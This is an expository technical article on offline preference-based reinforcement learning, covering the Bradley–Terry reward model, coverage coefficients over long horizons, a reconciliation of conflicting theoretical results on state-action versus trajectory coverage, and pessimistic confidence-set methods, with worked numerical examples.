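# Offline preference-based reinforcement learning and adversarial policy optimisation

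## Learning from logged comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. In offline preference-based reinforcement learning (offline PbRL), the program learns only from logs of past behaviour and judgements of which of two logged episodes went better. It receives no numerical scores and cannot try an action to see what follows. A hospital would have this kind of data if its clinicians had compared some pairs of its past treatment records, as would a robotics laboratory that had compared some of its old test runs.

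*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) presented offline preference-based reinforcement learning as a new problem and tested a method on simulated control tasks. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proved guarantees for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) then extended such guarantees to more general reward models, including neural networks.

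### Trajectories, policies and returns

The usual formal setting is an episodic Markov decision process. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps $H$, the horizon. At step $h$ the environment is in some state $s_h$ (a patient's condition, say, or the positions and speeds of a robot's joints) and the program takes an action $a_h$. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability $P_h(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)$ that depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions: $\pi_h(a\mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. One episode under a policy yields a trajectory

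$$\tau=(s_1,a_1,s_2,a_2,\dots,s_H,a_H).$$

A segment is a short piece of a trajectory. Experiments mostly compare segments, while the theory mostly compares whole trajectories.

Each state-action pair carries a reward $r_h(s,a)$, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, $r(\tau)=\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)$. In offline PbRL the true reward, written $r^\star$, is an assumption about what the judges care about; it appears nowhere in the logs. The value function $V_h^{\pi}(s)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ can expect from step $h$ onwards, starting in state $s$. The action-value function $Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expectation with the first action fixed to $a$. The two satisfy the Bellman equations, which tie each step to the next:

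$$Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V_{h+1}^{\pi}(s')\big],\qquad V_h^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)\big],$$

with $V_{H+1}^{\pi}=0$. The value of a policy as a whole, $J(\pi)$, is its expected return from the start of the episode.

Zhan and colleagues relax this setup by letting the return be any function of the whole trajectory, which suits text that a reader can only grade when it is complete. The best policy may then need to depend on everything that has happened so far, not just the current state.

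The logs come from a behaviour policy $\mu$, which is whatever person, rule or older program chose the actions. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) divides the data into two parts. The preference dataset holds $M$ entries $(\tau^{m,0},\tau^{m,1},y^m)$, each with two trajectories drawn independently from $\mu$ and a label $y^m$, which is 1 if the judge preferred $\tau^{m,1}$ and 0 if the judge preferred $\tau^{m,0}$. The second part holds trajectories from $\mu$ that nobody has compared. These unlabelled trajectories are usually far more numerous, because logging takes little effort and judging takes human time. They show how the environment responds to actions, but not which outcomes the judges favour. According to *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), most existing methods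 first fit a reward or preference model to the labels, then run offline reinforcement learning on the unlabelled data.

The learner must return a policy $\hat\pi$ whose value is within a chosen error $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's, so that $J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\le\varepsilon$. Zhan and colleagues compare $\hat\pi$ with any target policy instead of $\pi^\star$, which is often more realistic because the logs may not cover what the best policy would do.

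### From comparisons to a reward model

Recovering a reward from labels takes an assumption about how judgements arise. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for ranking items through pairwise contests, and new work such as *PrefO2O* (2026) still relies on it. The probability that a judge prefers one trajectory depends only on how far its return exceeds the other's:

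$$\Pr(\tau^1\succ\tau^0)=\sigma\big(r^\star(\tau^1)-r^\star(\tau^0)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Two trajectories with equal returns are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 gives the trajectory with the higher return a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. The logistic curve $\sigma$ is one link function, an increasing curve that turns a difference in returns into a probability. Theoretical papers write a general link function as $\Phi$.

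The learner then searches a class of candidate reward models for the one under which the recorded labels were most probable. This is the maximum-likelihood fit:

$$\hat r\in\arg\min_{r}\;-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big\{y^m\log\sigma\big(r(\tau^{m,1})-r(\tau^{m,0})\big)+(1-y^m)\log\sigma\big(r(\tau^{m,0})-r(\tau^{m,1})\big)\Big\}.$$

Each label adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the candidate assigned to it. The penalty is about 0.05 if the candidate gave 95% to the judge's actual choice, and about 3 if it gave 5%. Christiano and colleagues refine this by counting a tie as half a vote for each side and discarding pairs that the judge could not compare. They also assume that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one clip is clearly better, and under the basic model such mistakes would almost never happen.

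Only differences in return enter the formula. If a candidate $r$ is replaced by $r+c$, with the same constant $c$ added to every trajectory's return, then

$$\big(r(\tau^1)+c\big)-\big(r(\tau^0)+c\big)=r(\tau^1)-r(\tau^0),$$

and every predicted probability stays as it was. No quantity of comparisons can therefore reveal that a trajectory has a return of 5; comparisons can only reveal that it has 5 more than some other trajectory. The choice of policy does not suffer, since the constant raises the value of every policy equally. Each method still has to fix the zero somewhere. Zhu and colleagues require the weights in their linear reward to sum to zero. Christiano and colleagues rescale the learned reward to have mean zero, on the ground that its position is "underdetermined". Zhan and colleagues measure every policy against a reference distribution of trajectories, for which they recommend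 the logs themselves: the labels limit the error in a difference between two returns, and leave the error in any single return without limit.

Unlike the zero, the size of a difference has a meaning under the model, because it reflects how inconsistent the judges are. If judges prefer $\tau^1$ in 73 cases out of 100, the gap is about 1. If they prefer it every time, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite gap maximises it. Theoretical work deals with this by assuming a bound. Zhan and colleagues, for instance, admit only reward models whose returns lie between 0 and some maximum.

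That bound also governs how hard it is to work back from labels to returns. Labels give an estimate of a probability, and the learner has to invert the link function to obtain a difference in returns. Where the curve is steep, a small error in the probability becomes a small error in the difference. Where the curve is nearly flat, the same error becomes a very large one. The constant $\kappa$ expresses the worst case. For differences between $-R$ and $R$,

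$$\kappa=\frac{1}{\inf_{|x|\le R}\Phi'(x)},\qquad\text{and for the logistic curve}\qquad \kappa=2+e^{R}+e^{-R}.$$

The error in the difference is at most $\kappa$ times the error in the preference probability.

| Largest difference in return, $R$ | Chance that the better trajectory wins at that difference | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 22,000 |

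The last row is easier to understand in terms of how often the judge errs. At a difference of 10, the judge picks the worse trajectory about once in 22,000 comparisons, and at a difference of 9, about once in 8,100. To tell 9 from 10, a learner would have to estimate the frequency of an error so rare that most preference datasets are too small to contain one. In the guarantee that Zhan and colleagues prove, the sufficient number of comparisons grows with $\kappa^2$, so raising $R$ from 3 to 10 multiplies it by roughly a million. The bound that Zhu and colleagues prove contains the reciprocal of $\kappa$. These worst-case figures can be far too pessimistic for a dataset in which most pairs are close, because the factor is only about 4 near a tie.

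### How the setting differs from its neighbours

Preference-based learning first worked at scale in an online form. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, three processes run in parallel. The policy acts in the environment and produces new trajectories. The program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from these trajectories and sends them to a person to compare. It also refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and the policy trains on the latest version. With 700 human labels, policies trained this way performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward across a set of simulated robotics tasks. When the policy moves into situations that the reward model scores wrongly, clips of those situations go to the person for comparison, and the next fit can correct the error.

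Christiano and colleagues also tested the system with synthetic labels gathered only at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. They concluded that feedback has to continue throughout training. Offline PbRL is more restricted than their experiment, because the learner gets no new labels and also cannot interact with the environment, whereas their policy could keep playing Pong.

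Ordinary offline reinforcement learning, which Jiang and Xie (2025) survey in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, also rules out interaction, but its log records a reward after every action. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that many real logs record only whether a proof was accepted, whether a patient recovered, or which of two finished trajectories a person preferred. Such a label covers the whole episode and doesn't show which of the $H$ steps deserve the credit. Ren and Xie show that when each trajectory has one noisy total score instead of step-by-step rewards, the achievable error grows by an extra factor of $H$, whichever algorithm the learner uses.

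Imitation learning also needs no rewards, but it depends on an expert, because it either copies the expert's behaviour or infers the expert's goals from it. Offline PbRL can start from logs of any quality, because the labels, rather than the logs, define the task. In one experiment by Shin and colleagues, the logs showed a simulated robot moving between random points in a maze, and a person stated a preference for anticlockwise motion. The resulting policy circled the maze continuously, although no segment in the logs contained a complete circuit. A policy that copied the logs would have kept moving between random points.

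The first of two reasons to accept such a restricted setting is that interaction can be dangerous or expensive. Jiang and Xie cite adaptive clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems, where patients, students and users are part of the environment. No accurate simulator of them exists, and an online algorithm would try out poor decisions on real people, especially early on, when it has learned the least. Shin and colleagues make the same case for robots, whose trial runs can be unsafe and whose simulators must be very accurate to be useful.

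The other reason is that human judgements take time and money to collect. *PrefO2O* notes that comparisons are often easier to give than demonstrations, and Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Their contractors needed three to five seconds for each comparison, so 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 of work at the US minimum wage. But they were comparing short clips of simple games. A doctor comparing two courses of treatment takes longer and costs more. Zhan and colleagues also point to latency, since an online system has to wait for its judges.

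Scarce labels are a weaker reason than dangerous interaction for relying only on logged comparisons. A learner that can't interact safely has to work from the logs, but if only labels are scarce, it can keep the logs fixed and still ask people for a few well-chosen new comparisons of logged segments, as Shin and colleagues do.

### An example with three trajectories

A small example shows how a learned reward can go wrong. Suppose an episode can follow only three trajectories, A, B and C, and a policy picks one of them. In the logs, A makes up 59% of episodes, B 40% and C 1%. Judges have compared B with A 100 times and preferred B 73 times. They have compared C with A twice and preferred C both times. Nobody has compared B with C. Random pairing produces counts this uneven because a pair drawn from these logs is about 40 times as likely to be A and B as A and C.

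Since only differences matter, A's return can serve as the zero. Suppose also that the returns of B and C relative to A lie between $-3$ and 3. Every comparison involves A, so the relevant $\kappa$ is about 22. The maximum-likelihood fit then splits into two separate problems. For B's return $b$, the learner maximises

$$73\log\sigma(b)+27\log\sigma(-b),$$

and the maximum lies where $\sigma(b)=0.73$, which gives $b=\log(73/27)\approx 0.99$. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.23, so a hundred comparisons locate B fairly well. For C's return $c$, the learner maximises $2\log\sigma(c)$. This expression rises with $c$ all the way, so the fit stops only at the ceiling and gives C a return of 3. With a ceiling of 10 it would have given 10. The figure for C comes from the assumed bound far more than from the two labels.

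A greedy learner chooses the trajectory with the highest return under the fitted reward, which is C, with an estimated return of 3. Suppose that C is actually worse than A by 1, and that the estimate for B is right. The learner then receives $-1$, about 2 less than it would have received from B. It also does worse than if it had copied the behaviour policy from the logs, whose average return is $0.40\times0.99-0.01\times1\approx0.39$.

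This result can plausibly arise by chance. If C is worse than A by 1, it wins a single comparison 27% of the time and two out of two 7% of the time. Real logs hold many rare trajectories, and the greedy learner takes the maximum over all of them. With fifty trajectories like C, each worse than A by 1 and compared with A twice, the chance that at least one wins both comparisons is about 98%. The fit would put that trajectory at the ceiling, and the learner would choose it. More comparisons of B with A would not prevent this, because they carry no information about these trajectories.

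In larger problems the same error appears as overoptimisation: the policy's score on the learned reward keeps rising while its true return falls. Zhu and colleagues prove that collecting more data does not always fix this. They construct a one-step problem with four actions, and a way of sampling the comparisons, for which the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons greater than one. On the same problem, if a learner ranks policies by a deliberately low estimate of their value, its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

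## How much the logs must cover

The greedy learner in the three-trajectory example failed on C, which made up only 1% of the logs. A coverage coefficient measures this kind of gap by comparing how often a target policy does something with how often it appears in the logs. Guarantees for offline PbRL usually contain one of these coefficients, and a guarantee is meaningless if its coefficient is infinite. Over long episodes, the choice of coefficient can determine whether a guarantee requires a few thousand comparisons or more than anyone could collect. Two theoretical papers have results on this choice that look contradictory, but they differ because of how the logs were generated.

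### Ratios between a policy and the logs

Let $d^{\pi}(\tau)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ produces the trajectory $\tau$, and let $\mu(\tau)$ be the probability of the same trajectory in the logs. Trajectory concentrability is the largest ratio between the two:

$$C_{\mathrm{tr}}(\pi)=\max_{\tau}\frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}.$$

In the example, a policy that always picks B has a ratio of $1/0.40=2.5$, and one that always picks C has a ratio of $1/0.01=100$. A policy has an infinite ratio if it can produce a trajectory that has no chance of appearing in the logs.

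State-action concentrability applies the same idea to one step at a time:

$$C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)},$$

where $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi$ reaches state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there, and $\mu_h(s,a)$ is the corresponding probability in the logs. This ratio never exceeds trajectory concentrability, as Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show in one line. The probability of a state-action pair is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that pass through it. If no trajectory is more than 100 times as likely under the policy as in the logs, no such sum can be either.

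Both ratios can be computed for one policy or for many. Single-policy coverage uses the ratio for the target policy only. All-policy coverage uses the largest ratio over every policy that the learner might return. In the example, the single-policy ratio for the target B is 2.5, while the all-policy ratio is 100, because always picking C is one of the available policies. A greedy learner generally needs all-policy coverage, because its search could end at C. Pessimistic methods can work with coverage of the target alone.

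### How the ratios diverge over long episodes

Zhan and colleagues state that, for any $C\ge 1$ and any horizon $H$, some problem has a state-action concentrability of $C$ and a trajectory concentrability of $C^H$, so the gap between the two ratios can be exponential in $H$. Their proof uses a more extreme case, in which the logs never contain the target's trajectory and the trajectory ratio is infinite. A simpler construction gives exactly $C^H$. Suppose there is a single state, and at every step the logs contain the target's action with probability $1/C$, independently of the other steps. The ratio at each step is then $C$, and the ratios multiply over the $H$ steps.

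| Horizon $H$ | $C^H$ for $C=1.1$ | $C^H$ for $C=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 117 | about $10^{15}$ |
| 100 | about 13,800 | about $10^{30}$ |

Jiang and Xie use the case $C=2$ to explain what they call the curse of horizon. The behaviour policy tosses a fair coin at every step, and the target policy always takes the same action. With 20 steps and 10,000 logged episodes, each action appears about 5,000 times at every step, which is plenty for a problem with one state. Yet the chance that any episode matches the target from start to finish is about 1%. A method that reweights whole logged trajectories to imitate the target therefore needs an enormous dataset for an easy problem. The trajectory ratio stays small if the ratio at each step is only about $1+1/H$, but then the target hardly differs from the behaviour policy.

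The problem is easy because all action sequences pass through the same state. A learner that sees the reward after each action can estimate two rewards per step and add them up. A judge who compares whole trajectories doesn't supply those separate rewards, so state-action coverage is less obviously enough.

### Coverage relative to the reward models

Neither ratio takes account of what the learner already assumes about rewards. Zhan and colleagues define a coefficient that does. For a candidate reward model $r$, let

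$$\Delta_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)=\big[r^\star(\tau^0)-r^\star(\tau^1)\big]-\big[r(\tau^0)-r(\tau^1)\big]$$

be its error about the difference between two returns. Let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be the distributions that supply the two trajectories in each logged pair, and let $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the reference distribution against which the learner measures policies. Write $u_r(\pi)$ for the average of $\Delta_r$ when $\tau^0$ comes from the target policy and $\tau^1$ from the reference, and $e_r$ for the root of its average square over logged pairs. The coefficient for a class $\mathcal G_r$ of reward models is then

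$$C_r(\pi)=\sup_{r\in\mathcal G_r}\frac{\max\{u_r(\pi),\,0\}}{e_r}.$$

A good fit to the labels keeps the denominator small, and $C_r$ is the largest factor by which an error can grow from the logs to the target. Only candidates that underrate the target relative to the reference affect $C_r$, because the numerator is zero for those that overrate it. Pessimism handles the separate danger of overrated policies.

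With $\mu_1$ as the reference, $C_r$ is at most $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{tr}}}$. An average can't exceed the root of the average square, and replacing $\mu_0$ by $\pi$ multiplies an average square by at most $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi,\mu_1}[\Delta_r]\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi,\mu_1}[\Delta_r^2]}\le\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{tr}}\,\mathbb E_{\mu_0,\mu_1}[\Delta_r^2]}.$$

The number of comparisons that suffices for their algorithm, FREEHAND, grows with $C_r^2$. If any return is possible for any trajectory, and both trajectories in a pair come from the same logs, a policy that always follows one trajectory has $C_r^2=(C_{\mathrm{tr}}-1)/2$. This is 0.75 for the policy that always picks B and 49.5 for the one that always picks C. The guarantee therefore requires 66 times as many comparisons to compete with C as with B.

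Assumptions about the reward can shrink the coefficient a great deal. In the linear case of Zhu and colleagues, the return is a weighted sum of a trajectory's known features, which form a vector $\phi(\tau)$. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $(\phi(\tau^0)-\phi(\tau^1))(\phi(\tau^0)-\phi(\tau^1))^{\top}$ over the logged pairs. The coefficient is then

$$C_{\mathrm{lin}}(\pi)=\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v},\qquad v=\mathbb E_{\tau^0\sim\pi,\ \tau^1\sim\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\phi(\tau^0)-\phi(\tau^1)\big].$$

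It is large when the target differs from the reference along a direction in which the logged pairs hardly differ from each other. Zhan and colleagues show that $C_r$ is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{lin}}$ for such rewards, if the average in its denominator runs over the actual logged pairs.

Suppose that the return in the coin-toss example is a sum of per-step rewards, and let feature $h$ be 1 if the trajectory takes action 2 at step $h$ and 0 otherwise. The feature differences between two random logged trajectories are independent across steps and each have variance $1/2$, so $\Sigma$ is half the identity matrix. A policy that always takes action 2 is $1/2$ above the log average in every feature, so $C_{\mathrm{lin}}^2=H/2$. This is 10 at 20 steps, whereas the same logs would give $C_r^2\approx 524{,}000$ if rewards could be any function of the whole trajectory.

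The coefficient can be finite even when the target's trajectory is absent from the logs. In a two-step example, the logs contain the action pairs (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1) in equal shares. The target's pair, (2,2), never appears, so its trajectory ratio is infinite. But with additive rewards, $r(2,2)=r(1,2)+r(2,1)-r(1,1)$, so the comparisons determine everything the learner needs, and $C_{\mathrm{lin}}=2$.

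### The case against state-action coverage

Zhan and colleagues prove that a small state-action ratio does not guarantee learning from trajectory comparisons, even when the return is a sum of per-step rewards. With actions relabelled, the smallest version of their construction has two steps, one state per step and two actions. The logs contain only the action pairs (1,1) and (2,2), equally often. Each action appears in half of the episodes at each step, so the state-action ratio is at most 2 for every policy.

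Under reward model P, action 1 earns 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, while action 2 earns 0 at the first and 1 at the second. Reward model Q swaps the two actions' rewards.

| Action pair | Return under P | Return under Q | Share of these logs | Share if the actions were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| (2,2) | 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| (1,2) | 2 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
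| (2,1) | 0 | 2 | 0% | 25% |

Both logged trajectories have a return of 1 under both P and Q. The judge is therefore indifferent in every comparison and picks either trajectory with equal probability, so no number of labels can help distinguish P from Q.

The learner must still choose a policy. The best policy under P plays (1,2), the best under Q plays (2,1), and each earns 2 under its own model. Any policy's returns under P and Q add up to 2, so its losses relative to the best returns add up to 4 − 2 = 2. The learner therefore loses at least 1 under P or Q, which is at least half of the best return.

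The same argument works for any ratio $C\ge 2$ if one trajectory makes up $1/C of the logs and the other makes up the rest. It extends to longer horizons by adding steps without reward. For ratios between 1 and 2, Zhan and colleagues let some episodes start in a harmless second state, and the unavoidable loss shrinks in proportion to $C-1$. They conclude that trajectory-level coverage can't be relaxed to state-action coverage without further assumptions, and suggest looking for these in the structure of the reward.

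Another of their lower bounds shows that the number of comparisons must grow with trajectory concentrability in general, but it doesn't show that state-action coverage is insufficient. In its proof, one rare trajectory makes up a share $1/C$ of the logs and has a return slightly above or slightly below that of everything else. Random pairs seldom include this trajectory, so finding out which requires about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. The rare trajectory takes action 1 at every step and the common one takes action 2, so the state-action ratio for the rare one is also $C$, and the construction can't separate the two ratios. Its rewards also attach to whole trajectories rather than single steps. The case against state-action coverage under per-step rewards therefore depends on the two-step construction alone.

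### The case for it

Jia and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They set out to test a common view in work on language models, that feedback on final outcomes is fundamentally harder to learn from than feedback on each step. Their main tool is the change of trajectory measure lemma. Let $f(s,a)$ be a reward model's error at a single state-action pair, and let $f(\tau)$ be the sum of those errors along a trajectory. If the logs come from a policy $\mu$, then for any other policy $\pi$

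$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[f(\tau)^2\big]\;\le\;7425\,H^3\,C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)\;\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[f(\tau)^2\big].$$

An error that is small over whole logged trajectories therefore stays fairly small over the target's trajectories. The bound on its growth is polynomial in the horizon and uses the state-action ratio as its coverage term. The constant is far too large for practical planning, but the dispute turns on the form of the bound.

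The result is surprising because a reward model's errors can cancel. The model might be wrong by $+1$ at one step and by $-1$ at another, which leaves the total correct on every logged trajectory but wrong on others. The proof shows why this can't do much harm when the logs come from a Markov policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone.

Suppose the total error is close to zero on nearly all logged trajectories, and let $s$ be a state that appears often in the logs. Given $s$, what happens before it is statistically independent of what happens after it. If the error accumulated before $s$ varied much between episodes, the later errors could not reliably cancel it, and the total would often be far from zero. The earlier errors must therefore add up to nearly the same number, say $g(s)$, whichever route led to $s$, and the later errors must add up to nearly $-g(s)$.

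This means that the error on each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ must be close to $g(s')-g(s)$. Steps that violate this are rare in the logs, and they are at most $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ times as frequent under the target policy, because the environment responds to a given action the same way under both policies. On trajectories without such steps, the terms telescope, because each $g(s')$ that one step adds is subtracted by the next, and the total is close to zero under the target policy as well. One factor of $H$ in the bound comes from adding up the rare violations over the steps. The other two arise because the small deviations can also add up over $H$ steps, and the bound applies to the square of their sum.

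A reward model can move reward from one step to the next and still rank policies correctly, as long as the amount moved depends only on the state between the two steps. The learner therefore doesn't need to work out exactly which step each reward belongs to.

Since only differences in return affect the labels, comparisons control how much $f(\tau)$ varies over the logs but not its average. That is enough, because a constant subtracted from the error at the first step removes the average and leaves the error additive. Jia and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood reward model then misjudges the difference between two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ by at most the order of

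$$H^{3/2}\,V_{\max}\,e^{2V_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{\max\{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi),C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi')\}}{M}},$$

up to a logarithmic term. Here $M$ is the number of comparisons and returns lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$. A greedy learner needs this bound for whichever policy it ends up choosing, so the result depends on all-policy coverage. The later analysis by Ren and Xie of a pessimistic algorithm, OPAC, replaces this with single-policy state-action coverage.

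### The assumption that differs

Both proofs are sound, and most of their premises agree.

| Premise | Proof that state-action coverage is not enough | Proof that it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Sum of per-step rewards | Sum of per-step rewards |
| Labels | Comparisons of whole trajectories | Comparisons of whole trajectories |
| Source of the two trajectories | The same for both | The same for both |
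| State-action ratio | At most 2 for every policy in the two-step case | Finite for the policies concerned |
| Origin of the logs | Any distribution over trajectories | One Markov policy |

The last row explains the contradiction. In the two-step logs, the second action always repeats the first, although the state at the second step is the same in every episode. No Markov policy behaves like this. A Markov policy that took each action half the time at each step would log all four pairs equally often. The judge would then sometimes compare (1,2) with (2,1), and would prefer (1,2) 88% of the time under P and 12% under Q. Five in eight comparisons would give the learner evidence about which model is true.

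We can check the lemma on the same numbers. Let $f$ be the difference between P and Q, which is 0 for (1,1) and (2,2), 2 for (1,2) and $-2$ for (2,1). For a policy that always plays (1,2), the average of $f^2$ is 4. In the logs with independent actions it is 2, so the error doubles, which is well within the lemma's bound. In the correlated logs it is 0, and no finite multiple of 0 can bound the policy's error of 4. The proof fails for these logs at the step that uses independence. The error before the second state is $+1$ or $-1$, and because the second action copies the first, the error after that state always has the opposite sign and the two cancel.

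Zhan and colleagues' definitions allow the two compared trajectories to come from different sources, but their proof of the lower bound draws both from the same distribution, so a difference in sources can't explain the bound. Using different sources would not make the impossibility result hold either. If the two trajectories are independent, the average squared error on their difference is at least as large as the variance of $f(\tau)$ under either source. The lemma therefore applies if one source is Markov and covers the target.

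Independence is sufficient but not necessary. The earlier logs with (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1) didn't come from a Markov policy either, but comparisons still determined the return of (2,2). The correlated logs fail because comparing their two trajectories can't separate the effect of the first action from that of the second.

### Logs from several policies

Real logs can easily violate the Markov assumption. Suppose one doctor gives drug 1 at both visits, another gives drug 2 at both, and the hospital pools their records. Each doctor follows a Markov policy, but the pooled records are the correlated logs of the two-step example. They contain no information about switching drugs, however many pairs a panel of clinicians compares. The same happens if a single doctor prefers to continue whatever treatment a patient started with.

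The damage is greater the more rarely patients switch drugs. If one patient in ten switches, half in each direction, the state-action ratio is still 2, but the squared error between P and Q is ten times as large on the target as on the logs. If one in a hundred switches, it is a hundred times as large. A low state-action ratio computed from pooled logs can therefore be badly misleading. Pooling does no serious harm if one of the contributing policies covers the target by itself. The lemma then applies to that policy's part of the logs, and the error bound is further divided by that policy's share of the logs.

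Adding detail to the state reveals the problem but does not solve it. If the state at the second visit records the first drug, the pooled logs come from a Markov policy. But no patient in the logs received drug 2 right after drug 1, so the state-action ratio becomes infinite for the policy that gives drug 1 and then drug 2. When the state contains the entire history, as it does for text generated word by word, the two ratios are equal.

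The additive return is just as necessary as the Markov logs. Ren and Xie study an objective on which an episode succeeds only if every step succeeds. They prove that a learner with outcome labels may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, even when the environment is deterministic and the state-action ratio is constant. In the coin-toss logs, if only one sequence of 20 actions succeeds, about one episode in a million is a success, and each failure rules out only one sequence. When the return can be any function of the whole trajectory, trajectory coverage remains the relevant condition.

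Even with additive rewards and Markov logs, the guarantee is polynomial in the horizon only if the range of returns stays fixed. The factor $e^{2V_{\max}}$, like $\kappa$, arises because judgements are nearly certain when returns differ greatly. If every step can earn up to 1, returns can reach $H$, and this factor can grow exponentially with the horizon. At ten steps, it is already about 485 million. The result of Jia and colleagues therefore removes the exponential dependence that comes from coverage, but not the one that comes from the label model. They regard the remaining dependence as a property of the Bradley–Terry model and not of their analysis.

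### Transitions and comparisons of single actions

When the learner doesn't know how the environment responds to actions, the logs must also cover the environment's transitions. Zhan and colleagues measure this coverage with a separate coefficient, $C_P$, which is the largest factor by which a candidate model's error about the next state can grow between the logs and the target policy. Even in their analysis, state-action coverage is enough to keep $C_P$ finite, because each logged step shows the next state directly. Unlabelled trajectories also show it, so a shortage of labels need not limit learning the transitions.

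A different kind of label avoids the whole-trajectory problem for rewards as well. Zhan and colleagues also analyse judges who compare two actions in the same state, according to the return that each would bring if the best policy took over afterwards. The coefficient $C_{\mathrm{act}}$ is the largest ratio between a candidate's squared error on the best policy's actions, each compared with a random alternative, and its squared error on the logged pairs of actions. It satisfies

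$$C_{\mathrm{act}}\le\left(\sup_{h,s}\frac{d_h^{\pi^\star}(s)}{\mu_h(s)}\right)\left(\sup_{h,s,a}\frac{\pi_h^\star(a\mid s)}{\mu_{0,h}(a\mid s)}\right)\left(\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sup_{h,s,a}\frac{1}{\mu_{1,h}(a\mid s)}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $\mu_h(s)$ is the distribution of the logged states, and $\mu_{0,h}$ and $\mu_{1,h}$ are the rules that supply the two actions. If both rules choose evenly between two actions, the second factor is at most 2 and the third is 1. Nothing multiplies over the episode. The exponential in the label model also becomes milder, since it depends on how much one action can matter and not on the range of the whole return.

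This guarantee also requires that the best action's lead over the alternatives is rarely very small, and the judges must know far more. In the two-step example, labels on the first action alone would distinguish P from Q, because action 1 leads by 1 under P and trails by 1 under Q. But to give such a label, a clinician would have to know how well each first drug works when followed by the best second drug, and the pooled records contain no patient who switched drugs.

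## Pessimism through confidence sets

Coverage of the target policy alone is enough only if the learner penalises policies that the logged data barely cover. One way to do this is to form a confidence set of all reward models that fit the preference labels almost as well as the best one, and to score each policy by its lowest value under any model in the set. This approach has strong guarantees, but it requires solving an optimisation problem that is intractable in general.

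### A good fit and a bad policy

The maximum-likelihood fit can be accurate by the usual standard and still mislead the learner. For linear rewards with $d$ features, Zhu and colleagues prove that the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)^{\top}\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)}\;\le\;\omega,\qquad \omega=C\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{M}},$$

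where $\theta^\star$ holds the true weights, $\Sigma$ is the matrix of feature differences from the linear coverage coefficient, and $C$ is a constant. The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error of the predicted return differences over the logged pairs. It goes to zero as the number of comparisons $M$ grows. But an average over logged pairs can hide a very large error on a pair that appears only once.

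In their four-action counterexample, two features matter, with true weights of $-1$ and $0.1$. (A third feature is always zero, and its weight only serves to make the weights sum to zero.)

| Action | Features | True reward | $C_{\mathrm{lin}}$ relative to action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | about $\sqrt M$ |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | $\sqrt M$ |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | about 1 |

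All but one of the $M$ comparisons are between actions 1 and 2, and the other is between actions 2 and 3. Action 2 is worse than action 3 but wins their comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the fit raises the first weight as far as the bound on the weights allows. Actions 1 and 2 then look better than actions 3 and 4, so the greedy policy takes one of them and loses at least 1.

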